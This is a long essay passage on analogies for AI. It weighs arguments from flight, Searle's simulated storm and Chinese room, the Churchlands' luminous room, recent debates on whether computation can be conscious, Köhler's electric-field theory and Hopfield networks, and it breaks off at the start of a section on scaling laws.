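*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, makes the best-developed argument from flight. It argues against the idea that transformative AI must be far off because the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient. Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s objecting to flying machines in the same way. The sceptic points out that birds flap while the machines have propellers, that birds may sense tiny eddies in the air and respond by instinct, and that they regrow damaged feathers. The sceptic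 adds that nobody knows how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. People built aeroplanes even though most of these claims were true.

Kokotajlo explains this by how evolution works. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain were enough to match a person, evolution wouldn't have produced one, because a brain that size would need ten times the energy and make birth even harder. A smaller, more intricate brain was a more efficient way to get the same abilities. A longer childhood would provide more experience to learn from, but also more chances to die, so it was safer for some behaviour to be instinctive. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could easily add refinements. A clever animal with no interest in reproducing would leave no descendants, so much of the brain's complexity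 may serve to direct an animal towards having offspring and contribute nothing to its intelligence.

Suppose you think AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build, and that if it is hard, the brain is bound to be complex. If there is a 99% chance that evolution would have made the brain complex even if AGI is easy, then learning that the brain is complex should raise your probability that AGI is hard from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or about 50.3%. If that chance is only 50%, your probability should rise to 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%. Kokotajlo's claim that the brain's complexity is "almost zero evidence" holds only if that chance is close to 99%.

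I think this part of the analogy would be well supported if it were only about how evolution tends to work, because the same pressures act on wings and brains. Both have to be light, use little energy and work well enough early in life. Norton requires an analogy to rest on a shared fact of this kind.

 

Kokotajlo's argument from flight removes a reason to think AGI is hard without giving a reason to think it is easy. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence seems to have evolved only once, which is some evidence that it is harder to find. His argument also addresses only a vague appeal to complexity. If Cao could show that people need a particular molecule for a particular ability, and that nothing else would do, his argument would not refute hers.

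Kokotajlo accepts this. He thinks anyone who points to a special property of the brain has to show that transformative AI needs it, and that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. His example is learning from little data. An AI that learned much more slowly than people might never be able to run a company, because the world would change before it had enough experience. If larger networks and decades of research also failed to close that gap, there would be good reason to expect a long wait for transformative AI.

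He sketched this argument without checking its claims, and suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible one about the energy efficiency of birds. His suspicion looks reasonable so far, since language models still train on vastly more text than a child hears, yet can do software tasks that take skilled people many hours. Slow learning may still matter in some jobs, especially those that produce little data.

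### Engines and the date of the first flight

Kokotajlo also argues that the date of the first aeroplane was fairly predictable. His graph compares the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time with that of bird muscle. Engines improved steadily, and powered flight began at about the time they matched bird muscle. He had guessed that this ratio was the key quantity before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wright brothers' engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired Amogh Nanjajjar to collect the rest of the data.

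Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many early engines, and for most steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive. The bar comes from a single species of bird. Kokotajlo doubts that these limitations change the overall conclusion, and he is probably right, since the claim is only about the decade in which flight began.

He concludes that insight and experiment decided who would fly first, but not when. The events of 1903 fit this fairly well. Samuel Langley's engine produced nearly four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' engine, but his aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on both of its launches. The Wrights, who had spent years working on gliders and steering, flew nine days after his second crash. So a good engine wasn't enough, but with two teams trying in the same month, someone would probably have succeeded before long.

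The Gossamer Albatross, a very light aircraft that Bryan Allen pedalled across the English Channel in 1979, is harder to explain. Kokotajlo estimates that even a fit person's muscles produce only about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. Flight therefore never physically required matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. People needed roughly that ratio with the designs and materials of 1903, but better designs and materials later reduced the requirement.

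For AI, Kokotajlo's equivalent of bird muscle is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. He deliberately leaves open how to measure either quantity. GPT-4's training in 2022 used more arithmetic than a human brain does in a lifetime, by Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation. But a network with a trillion weights has only a hundredth as many connections as a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses. People can reasonably disagree about whether AI companies have reached this milestone, which is harder to check than an engine's weight and power. Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence.

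He adds that extra power makes the design problem easier. A much stronger engine wouldn't have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly, but it would have let engineers succeed with cruder designs. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity, which he later admitted wouldn't have steadied it. The mistake doesn't refute his general point, but extra power doesn't solve the problem of control.

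### Alien flying and borrowed wings

In The Technium, Kelly draws a different lesson from aeroplanes. He calls a propeller bolted to a wide fixed wing "alien flying", because nothing in nature flies that way, and he expects machine minds to be just as alien. Others use aeroplanes to argue that copying nature helps. The Wrights studied birds and borrowed the wing, while the airships of their time were not based on birds. On this view, neural networks are like the wing, which was worth copying, and the chemistry of real neurons is more like the feathers, which the Wrights could leave out.

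Kelly describes how an aeroplane moves forward and his opponents describe how it stays up, and both are correct. To apply either description to AI, we would need to know which parts of a brain are essential to intelligence, as wings are to flight, and which can be left out, as feathers can. We can make this distinction for birds using aerodynamics, but we can't yet make it for brains using neuroscience, so the comparison can't show which features engineers should copy.

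Flight also gives limited support to Kelly's claim that human-like thought needs wet, human-like tissue. The analogous claim might be that bird-like flight needs bird-like tissue, but engineers have copied a gull's way of flying without copying its muscle. In 2011 the German company Festo demonstrated SmartBird, a robot with a carbon-fibre frame and an electric motor that flies by flapping and twisting its wings like a herring gull. It doesn't reproduce everything a gull does.

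People learn best when easy lessons come before hard ones, which suggests that neural networks should too, but the essay *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* reports no convincing demonstration of this at the time of writing. It recommends limiting such comparisons to one aspect of AI at a time. For flight, that means saying whether the comparison concerns how engineers reach their goal, when they reach it, or what kind of machine they build.

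### Measuring flight and measuring intelligence

Aeronautical engineers can calculate whether a wing will hold up an aircraft. The lift is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing and C is a number that depends on its shape and angle. The equation works for a gull and an airliner. With its pilot, the Wright Flyer had a mass of about 340 kilograms, and its wings had an area of 47 square metres. At 13 metres a second, it needed a C of about 0.7. At twice the speed, a quarter of the wing area would have been enough. This is why a powerful engine can make up for a poor wing.

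AI researchers have something similar for one quantity. As a language model gets larger and trains on more text, its errors in predicting the next word fall fairly smoothly. But this quantity is a poor guide to what a model can do. According to *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion weights did only modestly better at prediction than a version with 13 billion, giving the correct next token a typical probability of 17.7% compared with 14%. Yet the larger model got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, and the smaller one got 9.2%. Engineers can calculate how doubling an aeroplane's speed will change its lift, but nobody could have foreseen the jump in subtraction from the prediction errors.

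The lack of a theory needn't stop engineers. The Wrights had no full explanation of why wings produce lift, but they could measure it, and in 1901 they compared about 200 model wings in a homemade wind tunnel. AI researchers also have plenty of tests, so they can improve a system without a theory of intelligence. But they don't agree on how to combine the results. Kelly points out that a squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and there is no obvious way to weigh that ability against algebra.

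Flight has this problem too if we ask for more than staying in the air. An airliner is faster than any bird and carries far more, but it can't take off from a branch, catch a fish or repair its own wing. Engineers have built separate machines that hover, glide or perch, but no single aircraft does everything in the air that a gull does. The first aeroplane is therefore a better precedent for an extremely useful machine than for a fully general one. This fits Kokotajlo's claim that transformative AI could be inferior to people in some ways, but anyone who cites the Wrights as a precedent for AGI needs a further argument.

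### Kidneys, ammonia and albatrosses

Kokotajlo wanted a more thorough study of cases in which people tried to build something with an obvious counterpart in nature. If flight turned out to be typical, he would count that as strong evidence that transformative AI is near. Three other cases show how varied the results might be.

Aircraft have succeeded at long-distance flight without matching the energy efficiency of the best birds. AI Impacts (2020), a research group, compared how far animals and aircraft can move a given mass on a joule of energy. The wandering albatross averages 2.2 kilogram-metres per joule, against 0.32 for the human-powered Gossamer Albatross and between 0.02 and 0.06 for the Wright Flyer. A Boeing 747 that weighs 300 tonnes and burns 10 kilograms of fuel a kilometre manages about 0.7. The comparison favours the albatross, which takes much of its energy from the wind.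 But after more than a century of work, a very successful aircraft still uses about three times as much fuel energy for its weight as the bird does over the same distance, and this hardly matters to passengers.

Fertiliser is similar. Bacteria in the roots of clover turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia at soil temperature. Factories have made ammonia since 1913, but they need temperatures above 400°C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. Chemists have no industrial process that works under conditions as mild as the bacteria's, but they have matched the bacteria's output, and synthetic fertiliser helps to grow about half the world's food.

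Kidneys are a much less encouraging precedent. Dialysis machines filter the blood, as kidneys do, and Willem Kolff treated his first patient with one in 1943. But a typical patient still spends about 12 hours a week attached to a machine that does roughly a tenth of the cleaning healthy kidneys do. Kidneys also help control blood pressure and make a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so many patients need drugs as well. Surgeons who want to replace all of a kidney's functions transplant a living one. Cao's argument about the many jobs of a neuron would lead us to expect this difficulty.

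Whether AGI is more like an aeroplane or an artificial kidney depends on why the kidney has been so hard to build. Part of the reason is that it has to fit inside a body, run on very little power and touch blood for years without causing clots. An AI system has none of these constraints and can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as a town, just as a fertiliser factory can use heat and pressure that would kill a clover plant. In this respect, flight and fertiliser are better precedents for AGI than the kidney.

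A kidney also has many jobs, and in this respect AGI looks more like the kidney. Dialysis engineers picked the most urgent job and left doctors to deal with the rest, much as aeroplane designers ignored perching. Someone building AGI can't leave out the difficult tasks. But dialysis patients need a separate treatment for each missing function, whereas a single language model learns to translate, write programs and solve equations from the same kind of training. This evidence about AI itself makes the number of jobs less worrying than it is for kidneys. It would be more reassuring if the same training had also taught the models to judge which experiments are worth running.

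## Simulated storms and other physical comparisons with thought

An aeroplane flies, though not the way a gull does, while a flight simulator only imitates flight. People who deny that computers can think often say that a computer is like the simulator, because it copies the pattern of thinking without actually thinking.

### Why a simulated storm leaves everyone dry

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this argument. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody drenched and that a simulated fire burns nothing down. He asked why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. Spelled out, the argument is:

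1. Simulating a rainstorm on a computer produces no rain.
2. Thinking is like rain in this respect.
3. So simulating thinking on a computer produces no thinking.

The second step is an unstated premise, and it needs support because many things aren't like rain. The calculator on a phone simulates a pocket calculator, but when it multiplies 7 by 8, it gives the real answer, 56. Unlike rain, which is a substance, an answer is information and can be sent over the telephone, as when a mathematician dictates a proof.

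| What the computer simulates | What the real thing supplies | Does the simulation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A rainstorm | Water | No |
| A stomach | Digested food | No |
| A pocket calculator | Correct answers | Yes |
| A mathematician | Valid proofs | Yes, if every step is right |
| An autopilot | A plane that stays on course | Yes, once someone connects it to the controls |
| A person in pain | A feeling | Disputed |

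The storm comparison therefore fails for abilities judged by their results. If a program writes a proof and every step is correct, the theorem is proved, regardless of what happened inside the machine.

Searle also compared thinking with making milk and with photosynthesis, and said nobody expects to get milk or sugar from a simulation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in 1980 that a brain's job is to control a body, which is very different from making milk. That puts the brain in the same row of the table as the autopilot. In a dialogue that Douglas Hofstadter published in 1981, one speaker argues that a detailed enough simulation might contain people, and that the simulated storm would drench them. This reply is weaker because it assumes that simulated people have experiences, which Searle denies.

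Searle argued that a machine that prints "4" when asked for 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means four, even though its answer is correct. He supported this with the Chinese room thought experiment, in which he imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand Chinese. He concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't understand it either. Critics object that the understanding might belong to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

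Whether or not Searle is right, his argument assumes that the room has the ability. He writes that a system can have human capacities "without having any intentionality at all", where intentionality is the way a thought is about something. His argument therefore puts no limit on what a machine can do.

Some people defend computers against the storm comparison by saying that brains process information and storms don't. Searle thinks this argument relies on two different meanings of "process information". If it requires knowing what the symbols mean, computers don't do it. If it only requires turning inputs into outputs that an observer can interpret, stomachs and hurricanes do it too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that processing information is enough for a mind, but it doesn't change the table, because people don't use stomachs to answer questions.

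Searle also accepted that a man-made machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and that it might use different chemistry. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) compares this to cars, where an electric engine has to match a petrol engine's power to go as fast but can work quite differently. He called it "up for grabs" whether anything non-biological can think, and ruled out only the idea that a machine could think just because it ran the right program. But he never specified which of the brain's causal powers matter, so an engineer couldn't tell whether a particular chip had them.

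### A magnet in a dark room

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland answered Searle with a physical comparison of their own. In *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), they imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light is an electromagnetic wave. The critic stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. If Maxwell is right, this should produce electromagnetic waves, and therefore light. But the room stays pitch-black, and the critic concludes that moving electric and magnetic forces could never amount to light.

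The critic is wrong because he is moving the magnet far too slowly. The length of an electromagnetic wave is the speed of light divided by its frequency:

λ = c/f.

At one wave of the hand a second, λ is about 300,000 kilometres, more than three-quarters of the distance to the moon. Human eyes respond only to wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 billionths of a metre, so the hand would have to wave around 5 × 10¹⁴ times a second to produce visible light. The radiation is also extremely weak. If the critic instead used a ball with an electric charge of a millionth of a coulomb, and moved it 10 centimetres either way once a second, the ball would take more than six years to radiate as much energy as a single photon of green light. The room therefore contains electromagnetic waves that nobody could see.

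The gap in speed between Searle's room and a working computer is about as large as the gap in frequency between the magnet's waves and a lamp's light. The language model GPT-3 needs roughly 350 billion arithmetic steps to produce one token. A person doing one step a second would need about 11,000 years for each token, whereas a B200 chip at peak speed could do the arithmetic for more than 5,000 tokens a second. Searle insists that speed is irrelevant, because a slow thinker still thinks. The critic could likewise say that slow waves are still waves, and he would be right, but it wouldn't follow that he could tell what they were by looking.

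The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese. They also doubted that the rule-based programs of the time would ever think, mainly because those programs were bad at things brains do quickly. But they objected to his premise that manipulating symbols can never be enough for meaning. They thought it already contained most of his conclusion, and that the room only made the premise feel obvious. People once found it equally obvious that waves in the air couldn't be sound, or that lifeless matter couldn't make up a living thing.

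Searle replied in the same issue of *Scientific American* that his argument had nothing to do with common sense. He was attacking the view that a computer with the right program must be thinking because thinking is nothing more than running such a program. He also rejected comparisons between symbols and physical things like electromagnetic radiation. He argued that radiation has causal properties but 0s and 1s have none, since anything from silicon to beer cans can stand for them.

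Searle is right that light is the same physical thing whether it comes from a candle or a star, while two machines running the same program may have nothing physical in common. But a running program is still a physical process. Its voltages switch other voltages and can move a robot's arm. The symbols in a printed program do nothing, just as Maxwell's equations don't produce light.

The luminous room is therefore a good reason to distrust the feeling that nothing in Searle's room could understand, but it isn't evidence that something does. Maxwell had evidence that light is an electromagnetic wave, because he calculated from electrical measurements how fast such waves should travel and got a speed within 2% of the measured speed of light. Nobody has found a comparable match between a kind of computation and consciousness.

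### Who decides what a computer computes

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a new argument for the hidden premise. (He says that his conclusions are not his employer's, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).) He claims that computation is a description of a physical process, not the process itself, and that the abstraction fallacy is to mistake the description for the process. Voltages in a chip change continuously, and someone, whom he calls the mapmaker, has to decide which voltages count as which symbols. The same changing voltage could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for a series of share prices. Lerchner argues that if computation exists only because an experiencing mapmaker interprets it, computation can't be what produces experience. Like Searle, he allows that an artificial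 system could be conscious, but only because of its physical make-up.

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend and extend this argument. They describe a logic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts. If 5 volts means "true", it is an AND gate, because the output is true only when both inputs are. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate is an OR gate, because the output is true when either input is. The hardware alone doesn't determine which it is. They add that a chess program could equally control a strip of coloured lights in an art gallery, so what the program is doing depends on how people use it.

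We choose the gate's labels, but they don't change what it does. If both inputs are at 5 volts and an engineer drops one to 0, the output also falls to 0. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, base their reply on this difference between labels and physical behavior. They grant that nothing that depends on an observer's labels could make a system conscious. They require any computational property that might do so to stay the same when someone renames the parts, and to consist of parts that constrain one another in a way that shows when someone interferes with them.

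Ma and Kanai give the example of a small network that stores a few stable patterns. If a small disturbance knocks one unit out of place, the others pull it back. A table listing the network's output for every input would give the same answers, but it would have no units that correct each other. This difference doesn't depend on labels. Ma and Kanai don't suggest that the network is conscious, since they offer only minimum conditions for consciousness.

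Ma and Kanai admit that scientists have to choose where a system begins and ends and which interventions to consider. Lerchner could call that mapmaking too. They answer that such a choice can be wrong, because experiments may fail to find the effects it predicts, whereas a label can only be unusual. I find this convincing up to a point, since the heart pumps regardless of where an anatomist decides it stops and the arteries start.

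This dispute matters much less for what a system can do. Passengers care whether an autopilot's voltages move the rudder correctly, and relabelling those voltages doesn't change the plane's course.

### Sugar and the right level of detail

Ma and Kanai return to Searle's example of photosynthesis. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, make glucose, but a graphics chip simulating a chloroplast doesn't, because its components don't respond to light, temperature and chemicals in the same way. Glucose is a particular molecule, so making it requires the right chemistry.

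Whether consciousness is like glucose depends on which level of description it belongs to. If it depends on molecules, a digital computer can't have it, for the same reason that the simulated chloroplast can't make glucose. If it depends on a broader pattern of causes and effects, a computer might have it, provided the machine has that pattern and not just a description of it. Defenders of biological computationalism would reject this choice because they think the brain's levels can't be separated. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that their conditions don't decide between living tissue and silicon.

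Comparing a simulated mind to a simulated storm doesn't settle whether the mind is conscious. People who say it feels nothing because a simulated storm is dry are assuming that feeling is like wetness, and people who say it must feel because a simulated sum is a sum are assuming that feeling is like addition. Either side needs a reason based on what is known about consciousness.

Bishop and Nasuto say that instantiating something, as opposed to simulating it, means being the relevant physical process. A storm is made of pressure differences and moving moisture, while a weather program is made of voltages in silicon. They think we can test for consciousness the same way, by checking whether a system is the process that constitutes it. But we can apply the test to storms only because we already know what storms are made of. People disagree about what process constitutes consciousness, so the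 test can't settle whether a system is conscious until someone has identified that process.

Their candidate is metabolism, or more exactly autopoiesis, a living thing's continual production of itself. Like Jaeger, they argue that nothing matters to a program because it has no life to maintain. Their most striking new evidence concerns *Stentor*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system. It contracts when something touches it, but less often after repeated touches, and its daughter cells can inherit the change. Bishop and Nasuto say that the cell isn't running a program and that its learning is the chemistry itself. That may be true of *Stentor*, but a toy robot can also be programmed to flinch less after each tap until it stops. If learning means changing with experience, the robot has learned too. Nobody has shown that *Stentor* feels the touches, so we don't know whether it would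 meet a definition of learning that requires feeling.

Bishop and Nasuto also describe an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues used a culture of living rat neurons to control a small wheeled robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, but showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that living tissue isn't enough without the self-maintaining organisation of a whole animal. The result gives reason to doubt that adding neurons to a machine would give it a mind. It is weak evidence that the lack of self-maintenance was to blame, because the culture also lacked nearly everything else in a rat's brain.

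Bishop and Nasuto reject Kanai's approach, arguing that "the right causal organisation" is a type, and types are abstract, so a mapmaker must decide which systems belong to it. But "storm" and "metabolism" are types too, and meteorologists decide how strong a wind has to be to count as a storm. If needing a definition made something unreal or dependent on an observer, Bishop and Nasuto's own account of consciousness would fail along with Kanai's.

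Even if Bishop and Nasuto's argument succeeded completely, it wouldn't show that no computer is conscious. They discuss the cognitive scientist Ron Chrisley's point that driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but that doesn't mean a McLaren can't win. Similarly, running a program might not be enough for consciousness, yet the machine running it could be conscious, perhaps because of something about its hardware. Bishop and Nasuto accept this logic but answer that the physical processes, not the computational description, would then fully explain the consciousness.

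### From consciousness back to ability

So far Bishop and Nasuto's argument concerns consciousness, and they grant that AI systems can reason, write and translate, often as well as competent people. In their conclusion, however, they claim that AGI, as the "full replication of human intelligence", can't come from computation alone. The main argument is roughly this:

1. Consciousness may affect what people do.
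2. Computation by itself doesn't produce consciousness.
3. So, if consciousness does have such effects, no system that only computes can do everything a conscious person can.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true, because different causes can have the same effect. Pain makes a person pull her hand off a hot stove, but a temperature sensor can make a robot do the same, and we don't need to suppose the robot feels pain. Bishop and Nasuto also need the premise that consciousness has effects no computation could reproduce.

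Penrose (1990) defends a premise of this kind, though he thinks uncomputable physics is likely only where present theory has an important gap. Bishop and Nasuto mention the theory he developed with Hameroff as one of several ways consciousness might act on the brain, but don't commit to any of them.

Another of these proposals, from Karl Popper and the neuroscientist John Eccles, shows why a mind's influence on the brain isn't enough to rule out a computer model. Chance partly determines whether a synapse releases its chemical signal when a pulse arrives. Eccles thought that a non-physical mind could influence the result without adding energy, by selecting among outcomes that physics already allows. Suppose, with invented figures, that a synapse responds to 30% of pulses, and that deciding to raise your arm increases this to 35%. A computer model could use 35% as well. The model would fail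 only if the mind's interventions followed no pattern that a computer could calculate or learn, and the proposal gives no reason to think so.

Bishop and Nasuto also argue that computation, being a description, has no causal power and so can't do what consciousness does. Their own reply to Chrisley answers this. If physical processes have all the causal power and descriptions have none, then the physical processes in a chip cause what the chip does, whether or not we call them computation.

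Finally, they rely on Robert Rosen, as Roli and colleagues did. Rosen and his student Aloisius Louie argued that no collection of mechanisms can add up to a self-producing organism. Bishop and Nasuto regard this as mathematically proven and explain it with two comparisons. Flat maps can cover every part of a curved surface without making it flat, and short straight lines can follow a curve as closely as you like without making it straight.

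Both comparisons suggest that the difference might not matter for performance. A regular 1,000-sided polygon drawn inside a circle is not a circle, but its perimeter is less than two parts in a million shorter than the circumference. Sailors reach port using flat charts, although the Earth is round. A machine that came that close to a person's performance in every task would be an AGI by any performance-based definition, even if Rosen was right that it could never be an organism.

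Bishop and Nasuto say that some human capabilities depend on being embodied, mortal and conscious, but they don't name a task that a computer would fail for this reason. If fully replicating human intelligence includes having a life to lose, a computer without one falls short by definition. Google DeepMind's definition requires only a level of performance, which a system could reach without having a life to lose.

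## Physics as a model of brains and neural networks

The simulated storm and the magnet in the dark room illustrate points about minds, but neither predicts anything measurable in a brain. Some other comparisons with physics do. Their inventors specified which quantity in a brain or an artificial network corresponds to which quantity in a physical system, then derived results that experiments could contradict. Such a comparison is a theory, and people can judge it by its predictions instead of by how alike the two systems look.

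### Köhler's electric fields

Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, had a theory of this sort, but the evidence went against it. Gestalt psychologists hold that people perceive organised wholes, not just collections of separate sensations. For example, we still recognise a tune in another key, even though every note has changed. *A Century of Gestalt Psychology in Visual Perception* (Wagemans, Elder and colleagues, 2012) describes how Köhler looked for similar wholes in physics in 1920. When an electric current flows through a fluid, a change at any point alters the flow everywhere else. Köhler proposed that such currents spread through the brain's visual system, passing between nerve fibres as well as along them.

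He also proposed that the currents have the same structure as what the person sees, a claim he called isomorphism. The likeness was functional, so a person could see a square without a square current in her head. But if one dot looks as though it lies between two others, the brain process for that dot should lie between the processes for the other two. If this were true, an engineer who copied a brain's wiring but ignored its electric fields would leave out the process that organises perception.

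Köhler reasoned that a current changes how well brain tissue conducts, and that this should divert later currents. He therefore predicted that someone who stares at one figure for a while should see the next one slightly displaced or misshapen. Neisser (2002), in *Wolfgang Köhler*, reports that Köhler and Hans Wallach found such after-effects, even in depth and in senses other than sight. But Neisser doubts that Köhler's theory is the best explanation for them. Neurons that respond less after long use could also distort the next figure, without any currents between the fibres.

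In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held recorded currents from the back of people's heads. The direction of the current changed in time with an object moving back and forth in front of them. This showed that currents accompany perception, as most theories of the brain would lead us to expect, but not that the currents organise what people see.

The better test was to disturb the currents and find out whether perception suffered. Karl Lashley and colleagues did this with monkeys in 1951, and Roger Sperry and his colleagues did it with cats in experiments published in 1955. They put several kinds of obstacle into the visual cortex:

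| Obstacle | Animal | Purpose | Effect on vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold foil strips and gold pins | Monkey | Give the currents an easy path through metal | None found |
| Many tantalum wires | Cat | Short-circuit the currents | None measurable |
| Plates of mica, an insulator | Cat | Block the currents | Some impairment |
| Criss-cross knife cuts | Cat | Stop nerve signals spreading sideways | Slight |

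Sperry's group found that the impairment from the mica plates matched the amount of tissue the plates had damaged, not their insulating effect. In the knife experiment, the researchers cut one cat's visual cortex as finely as they could. Four weeks later, the cat performed only one or two steps below its earlier standard and could still tell a triangle from similar shapes.

Lashley's group concluded that the currents were "not an important factor in cerebral integration", according to *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (Hunt and MacIver, 2026). Köhler replied that the experimenters had misjudged how their obstacles would affect the currents. Some physics supports him. A thin metal wire lying across a current disturbs it mostly close by, and the disturbance shrinks with the square of the distance. At five times the wire's radius, the disturbance is 4% of the original current.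 Metal in salty tissue can also build up a surface charge that keeps current out. But the wire then acts as an insulator, and the current bends around it about as much as it would have bent towards it.

The reply also fits badly with Köhler's explanation of after-effects. If staring at a figure changes the tissue enough to distort how the next figure looks, putting metal or mica in the cortex should distort vision too. A small distortion might not show in a cat's behavior, so the experiments didn't rule out every version of the theory. But to defend it, Köhler needed to calculate how much disturbance perception could tolerate and show that the obstacles had caused less than that.

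Hunt and MacIver think Lashley's experiment wrongly led neuroscientists to dismiss electric fields for decades. They favour theories that put such fields at the centre of consciousness, and describe newer evidence that the fields affect neurons. Fields as weak as 0.5 volts per metre can alter the activity of slices of brain tissue, and slow waves can cross a cut up to 0.4 millimetres wide, which no synapse could bridge. A field could therefore have crossed Sperry's knife cuts, so the cuts tested sideways nerve signals and not Köhler's fields. The results with wires and mica plates are harder to reconcile with Köhler's theory. Hunt and MacIver argue that Lashley disturbed only the surface while the fields fill the whole tissue, but his pins and Sperry's inserts went into the tissue. The newer results show that fields can influence when neurons fire, which is a much smaller claim than Köhler's.

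### Hopfield's magnetic memory

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the physics of magnets to explain how a network could recall a whole memory from part of it. In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). A coupling between each pair of spins determines whether the pair has less energy when the spins agree or when they disagree. As the magnet cools, its spins tend to settle into an arrangement with low energy.

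Hopfield's neurons correspond to the spins, with +1 for firing and −1 for silence, and the strengths of their connections correspond to the couplings. The network's energy is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the states of two units, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them, and the sum counts each pair once. To store a pattern, the network sets each wᵢⱼ to the product of the two units' values in that pattern. Units that should match get a connection of +1, and units that should differ get −1.

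A network of four units can store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). The first two units should match, and so should the last two, so w₁₂ = w₃₄ = +1. The other four connections are −1. When the pattern is intact, each of the six pairs contributes −1, so E = −6.

Now suppose that the second unit flips, giving (+1, −1, −1, −1). The three pairs that include it now contribute +1 each and the other three still contribute −1, so E = 0. To repair the pattern, the network updates one unit at a time. It adds up each unit's inputs, multiplied by the connection strengths, and sets the unit to +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. For the second unit the total is

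(+1)(+1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3,

so it flips back to +1 and the energy returns to −6. The totals for the other three units are +1, −1 and −1, which match their current states, so the network leaves them alone.

| Units flipped | Energy |
|---|---|
| 0 | −6 |
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −6 |

The last row is a false memory. Nobody stored (−1, −1, +1, +1), but it has the same energy as the real pattern, and the network will settle there if three units start out wrong.

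The method works in larger networks because an update can never raise the energy. A unit with total input h contributes −sᵢh to the energy, and giving the unit the same sign as h makes that contribution as low as possible. The network has a finite number of states, so the updates must eventually stop at a state where changing any single unit would not lower the energy.

The network stores several patterns by adding together the connection strengths for each one, so the patterns interfere with one another. Hopfield's simulations suggested that a network of N units could store about 0.15N random patterns. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated a limit of about 0.138N, using mathematics that physicists had developed for magnets with a jumble of conflicting couplings. A network of 1,000 units can store about 138 patterns and recall each with fewer than 2% of its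 units wrong. Adding many more patterns makes the network lose nearly all of them instead of getting gradually worse. Simulations agree with this prediction.

Whether brains work this way is a separate question. Hopfield's network has no pulses, no glia and none of the chemistry on Cao's list. A real neuron usually either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, while a Hopfield unit can do both. The model also requires every connection to have the same strength in both directions, and most synapses don't meet that condition. This mismatch is serious because the energy argument depends on that symmetry. Suppose unit 1 copies unit 2, while unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1. Starting from (+1, +1), unit 2 switches to −1, then unit 1 does, then unit 2 switches back to +1, then unit 1 does, and the cycle repeats forever. Because the network returns to its starting state, no energy could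 fall at every step. The model's "energy" also isn't measured in joules, so it has no connection with the brain's 20 watts.

Some brain circuits nevertheless settle into stable patterns, much as the theory suggests. Fruit flies have a ring of cells in which a single bump of activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. In 2017 researchers used light to create a second bump, and the original one died away, as this family of models predicts. The ring tracks direction rather than storing arbitrary memories, so the result supports the general idea of stable patterns more than Hopfield's particular network.

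Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, describes how Hopfield's network led to Geoffrey Hinton's early learning machines and then to modern AI. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work. Transformers are also closely related to a modified version of Hopfield's network. That version compares its current state with all the stored patterns at once and moves towards the best matches, roughly as a transformer picks out relevant earlier words.

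Physicists have also built a Hopfield memory from atoms that affect one another by exchanging light. Ganguli reports that it stores memories more robustly than the original network. So the same kind of memory can exist in a computer program, a cloud of atoms, and perhaps a brain. This is a more precise case of multiple realizability than Putnam's hungry octopus, because the equations specify what the systems have in common. However, an AGI would need much more than memory.

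### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes with the resources used to train it. For language models, performance usually means loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. If a model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula to several hundred language models:

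L = 1.69 + 406/N⁰·³⁴ + 411/D⁰·²⁸.

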